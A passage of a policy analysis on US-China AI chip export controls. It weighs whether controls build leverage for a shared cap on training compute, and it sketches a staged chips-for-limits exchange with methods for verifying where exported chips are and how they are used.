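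This plan is easy to start because the controls don't require China's consent. But a delay of seven or eight months would use up the American lead, and delaying further would require a larger lead or an agreement, which Amodei offers China little reason to sign. Bauschard also worries that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

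The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice.

### Pressure now, a deal later

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, explains more clearly how controls could lead to an agreement. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and thinks Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

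McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China kept its side of a deal. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed within nine months to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Or, as McGuire recommends, it could close every loophole in the controls while talking to China only about safety. This might widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement because better American models could help catch China cheating.

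This fits the earlier model, in which a smaller C makes a cap more attractive to China. But in that model, a wider lead also gives the United States more to lose from a cap. McGuire doesn't explain why an American government that rejects limits with an eight-month lead would accept them with a two-year lead.

The history that McGuire cites also counts against the plan. McGuire writes that Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union's arms control concessions contributed to its decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that an American columnist heard much the same in Beijing, where he was told that nuclear coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union". People who draw that lesson would be especially reluctant to negotiate from a weak position, and maximum pressure is meant to put them in one.

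Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also wants to separate safety talks from economic bargaining, and rejects any package deal. In the safety talks, each side would simply learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Keeping the two separate seems sensible for exchanging information, but it would be hard for a compute threshold, which would affect what the largest companies in both countries could build and sell.

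### A threat that China can end by agreeing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the view that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle China's AI development.

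Unlike McGuire's plan, a threat needs a condition, so Washington would have to tell Beijing which limits it wanted and which restrictions it would drop or not add in return. It would also have to offer China something better than second place. An equal cap would do that for training but not for inference, so China would probably want more chips too.

The threat is now somewhat weaker because Washington has already carried out much of it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 was probably one of the most damaging measures still available, and the government imposed it without publicly asking for anything on AI safety in return. Washington could now offer to suspend the rule, but the offer would work only if Beijing believed the suspension would last.

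### Measured sales and early relief

Limited chip sales would be a middle option between a blockade and free trade. AI Frontiers proposes that the United States sell China chips no better than those it can already make in quantity, and keep a compute advantage of perhaps eight or nine to one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, prefers a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the American advantage fell below ten to one.

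With 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 3 million in China, a target US-to-China ratio of nine to one would allow sales of about 330,000 to China, and eight to one would allow 750,000. Moolenaar's rule would allow none until the American stock grew. But the margin of error in estimates of China's stock is as large as the quota. If China had 3.5 million, selling it another 750,000 would bring the ratio down to about seven to one. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is larger than that 500,000 difference. AI Frontiers acknowledges the problem, noting that the Trump administration's and SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four.

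These proposals are meant to protect market share and the American lead, so they don't require China to limit training. Negotiators could add that condition, but a bigger difficulty is that Beijing has already turned away better chips than the ones proposed.

Others would ease the controls before any agreement. alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, favours this and isn't confident that superintelligence built in a liberal democracy would be good for humanity, which removes a common reason for protecting the American lead. Supporters of early relief argue that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China and that trust is scarcer. Critics reply that countries give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not before it. China could also take the chips and offer nothing. Something like this happened when Trump allowed H200 sales, and Carnegie Endowment (2025)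 found no sign that he had received anything in return. But the sales weren't a fair test of early relief, because Washington never presented them as a step towards limits on AI.

### Do the controls make China more willing to accept limits?

One side of this dispute argues that controls give China a reason to accept limits by making racing look like a losing option. The other argues that they make every proposed limit look like containment and push China to build its own chips. Both could be true, so China's interest in a threshold depends on which effect is larger.

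China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, uses three tests of economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay finds that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of the three.

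Access to AI chips seems to give the United States leverage, because Chinese companies need them badly. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei won't be able to replace the missing chips for several years, although smuggled and rented chips have been partial substitutes. But the United States also needs China's rare earths, so its advantage in chips doesn't extend to the relationship as a whole.

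The third test depends on the threshold. A cap near the size of China's largest training run would do little to constrain it, and chips might be enough to win its consent. A very low cap, or a licensing system under American control, would be a much larger demand. If Beijing believes its security depends on catching up, no plausible number of chips would persuade it to accept such a demand.

China's plan to replace foreign technology is much older than the chip controls, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. The controls have surely made the effort more urgent and given Huawei more customers. But Beijing kept restricting Nvidia's chips after Washington offered them, so lifting the controls probably wouldn't end the effort. This weakens the case against the controls made in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026), which calls them a policy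 of the past that only helps Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. It also weakens the case for using the controls as leverage, since China has less reason to accept a threshold in exchange for chips it wants to do without.

How much the controls are worth depends on how fast China's chip industry grows. The research firm Rhodium Group modelled two American policies, comparing the computing power in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington stops smuggling, restricts renting and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* gives these American advantages for 2030:

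| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chips | Strong growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, and raise it by about two-thirds if production grows quickly. The advantage is five to one under both strict controls with strong growth and looser controls with weak growth. So if strict controls caused the strong growth, the American advantage in 2030 would be no larger than under looser controls. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the benefit of strict controls depends on whether they speed up Chinese production.

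The next year or two should provide better evidence.

| Event | Would suggest that controls give useful leverage | Would suggest that controls mainly cause resistance |
|---|---|---|
| The remote-access rule starts to hurt Chinese labs | Beijing asks which limits would earn relief | Beijing suspends AI talks or retaliates |
| The American lead grows | Chinese officials propose limits on large training runs | Officials reject limits more firmly and spend more on chips |
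| Washington eases the controls | China accepts the chips but offers nothing on AI | China becomes more open to limits and inspection |
| Chinese memory makers expand | Output stays low despite large subsidies | Output beats forecasts because buyers can't get foreign memory |

The record so far doesn't clearly support either side. During four years of controls, China has not offered to limit training, but it has agreed to talk about AI risks. Washington has never offered to trade chip access for a training limit, so the controls' value as leverage remains mostly untested.

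Perhaps neither theory identifies the main influence on Beijing. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Beijing's position may well change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China might then want limits even with the controls in place, and the main obstacle would be finding terms that didn't look like surrender.

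### Who should move first?

Even if both governments want a deal, they have to decide who makes the first concession. This is difficult because some concessions are much easier to withdraw than others.

| US concession | What Washington could withdraw later | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | All access, almost immediately | Models it had already trained |
| Finished AI chips | Future deliveries and support | Working chips, for several years |
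| High-bandwidth memory | Future deliveries | The memory and any chips Huawei had built with it |
| Chipmaking tools | Servicing and spare parts | The machines and the experience of using them |

Beijing seems to want chipmaking tools and memory most, but access to these would also be the hardest concession for Washington to take back.

China, too, would make concessions it couldn't reverse. It couldn't take back what it had told the United States about where its chips were, or recover the months it had spent under a cap. But the cap itself is only a promise about the future, and a country with enough chips could break it the day after signing.

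If the United States relaxes its controls first, China receives the chips and then decides whether to accept a limit. This would address China's complaint that Washington talks about cooperation while holding China back. It would also increase the largest training run China could do, so accepting the limit would mean giving up more. If China then refused, Washington could restore the controls, but this would only affect future deliveries.

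If limits come first, China accepts the cap and inspections, and the United States relaxes the controls once it is satisfied. China would have good reason to doubt that the United States would follow through, because it has already changed its chip policy several times. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. If the act became law, a president who had promised chips to China might be unable to deliver them.

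A staged exchange reduces what each side can lose at any one time. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* points out that arms control has often worked this way, through ceilings, timetables, verification and phased reductions. For example, the 1991 START treaty spread its nuclear reductions over three phases and seven years.

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is a closer precedent, because it exchanged deliveries for limits. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors under inspection. In return, it was to get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and eventually two new power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but the oil often arrived late, partly because Congress was slow to pay for it, and the new reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which was another route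 to a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the deal collapsed.

Fuel oil suited delivery in instalments because North Korea burned it and needed more. Rented computing power also has to be supplied continuously, but chips keep working after delivery. Inspectors could also watch every exported Nvidia chip while a developer broke the cap on Huawei chips, much as North Korea ran a hidden uranium programme while inspectors monitored its plutonium facilities.

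### An illustrative staged exchange

This example is illustrative, and nobody has proposed its figures. The example assumes Washington has come to fear very large training runs, since otherwise it would have no reason to sign. Both countries agree to cap training runs at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above what Huawei's Horinger campus could perform in 90 days. If all goes well, China receives 300,000 H200s in six quarterly instalments of 50,000, each for a different declared data centre.

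| Stage | What both countries do | What China receives | If China breaches | If the United States breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration (months 1–3) | List all sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents | A freeze on new chip controls | The freeze ends | China stops sharing information |
| 2. Verified location (months 4–9) | Let inspectors count chips at the listed sites | Licences to rent 50,000 H100-equivalents from US cloud companies | The rentals stop until China accounts for the missing chips | China suspends inspections |
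| 3. Shared cap (from month 10) | Train nothing above 3 × 10^26 FLOP | The rentals continue | The rentals end and the US may leave the cap | China may leave the cap |
| 4. Deliveries (months 13–28) | Keep the cap and the inspections | 50,000 H200s every three months | The remaining deliveries stop | China may leave the cap and keep the chips |

China's declaration of its chips would have to come with an amnesty for smuggled ones, because the US could otherwise use it as evidence in prosecutions. Small sites can be left out because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 24 years to reach the compute cap.

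Responses at stage 2 should start gently, because failing to find a chip doesn't prove cheating. Nvidia, for example, said it later identified most of the Megaspeed chips that its audit had missed. Allowing, say, 30 days to explain a discrepancy would prevent poor record-keeping from ending the agreement. A training run above the cap is far more serious and would justify an immediate response.

Delivering the chips to separate sites gives inspectors time. A site with 50,000 H200s would need almost six months to reach the cap, so monthly visits could catch a forbidden run well before then. If China moved all 300,000 chips to one site, it could reach the cap in about a month. The agreement should therefore treat moving the chips without notice as a breach in itself.

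Suppose China breaks the cap after the third instalment. It keeps 150,000 chips, about 5% of its domestic stock, and loses the other 150,000. The American advantage in total chips falls from 10:1 to about 9.5:1, which Washington could tolerate. But because the instalments are small, the threat to stop deliveries is also rather weak. Losing 150,000 chips, about a sixth of Huawei's expected output for 2026, might not deter a government that badly wanted to train a larger model. Larger instalments would give China a stronger incentive to comply, but would leave it with more chips if it cheated.

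The threat also shrinks with every delivery, and after the sixth there is nothing left to withhold. To avoid this, the governments could replace the fixed total with an annual quota that lasts as long as the cap, or continue the rentals.

China also needs protection if the deal breaks down. The United States could store one instalment of chips in a third country, whose government would release it to China if the United States stopped deliveries without cause. This would help if the White House or Congress changed its mind, though Congress might well block the arrangement before it began.

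The example uses finished chips because inspectors can count them. Memory would probably interest Beijing more, but Huawei could build it into chips and send them anywhere in the country. If negotiators included memory, they would need inspectors at Huawei's packaging plants.

### What could inspectors verify about exported chips?

Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as being at an early stage. Some verification methods for exported chips are fairly close to practical use, though each is only a partial solution.

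The simplest way to check location is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed answer comes back within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres from the server. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Someone who extracted the key could fake the answer from another machine, so the key has to be very hard to extract.

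Location checks work well against smuggling, because a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be in China. The Chip Security Act, which MacCarthy says is also in the Senate's defence bill, would require businesses to track their chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for both mandatory location checks and a ban on sales to China.

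Under an exchange, the chips would be in China legally, so inspectors would need to know which building they were in, not just which country. Timing a chip's reply to a server is not precise enough, because every millisecond the chip takes to prepare its reply adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance, even if the server is next door. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites, compare serial numbers with delivery records, and use seals or cameras to monitor the racks between visits.

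Chinese officials may object to the signed messages. China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking functions when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. Officials might more readily accept equipment that is installed outside the chips and has been inspected by both governments.

Inspectors would rely mostly on contracts, ownership records, customer lists and cloud companies' access logs to find out who uses the chips. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to name certain remote users. These checks can catch a careless company but may miss one with a convincing front. They also can't control what happens to a finished model, so a civilian company could train one legally on declared chips and then give a copy to the armed forces.

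The most reliable way to check how the chips are used is still to calculate a site's maximum training compute from its chips and their running time. If that total is above the cap, inspectors need more evidence. Meters on power cables and network links can help distinguish training from serving users, because large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging data in step, while the load from serving users rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving because it includes a lot of inference. Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips would make a large training run across those groups much slower, but each group would still be useful for serving customers.

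A developer could also train a model to just below the cap, save it, and continue later or elsewhere. To catch this, inspectors would have to track saved models from one run to the next. They could ask the developer to repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the training and check that it produces the recorded result. That gives strong evidence about the declared run, but can't rule out another run on hidden chips.

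### The chips China makes itself

None of these checks on exported chips would reveal how Huawei's chips are used. A Chinese developer would need about 127,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in one place to break the example's cap with a 90-day run, or one in seven of those sold by March 2026. It could do so without moving any H200s from where China had declared them.

Huawei could add signing keys to its future chips, but American inspectors would have to trust that Huawei had kept no copies of the keys. Chips already in use would need some other kind of monitoring. Outside estimates are too rough to replace a count, because the uncertainty about Horinger alone is larger than two of the instalments in the example.

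Production records would help more, because inspectors could compare the number of logic dies leaving SMIC with the memory supplied to Huawei and the chips Huawei says it has sold. A large gap would suggest hidden chips. But China would have to open the factories it most wants to protect to the United States, which has spent four years trying to hold them back. China might ask for much more than 300,000 H200s in return.
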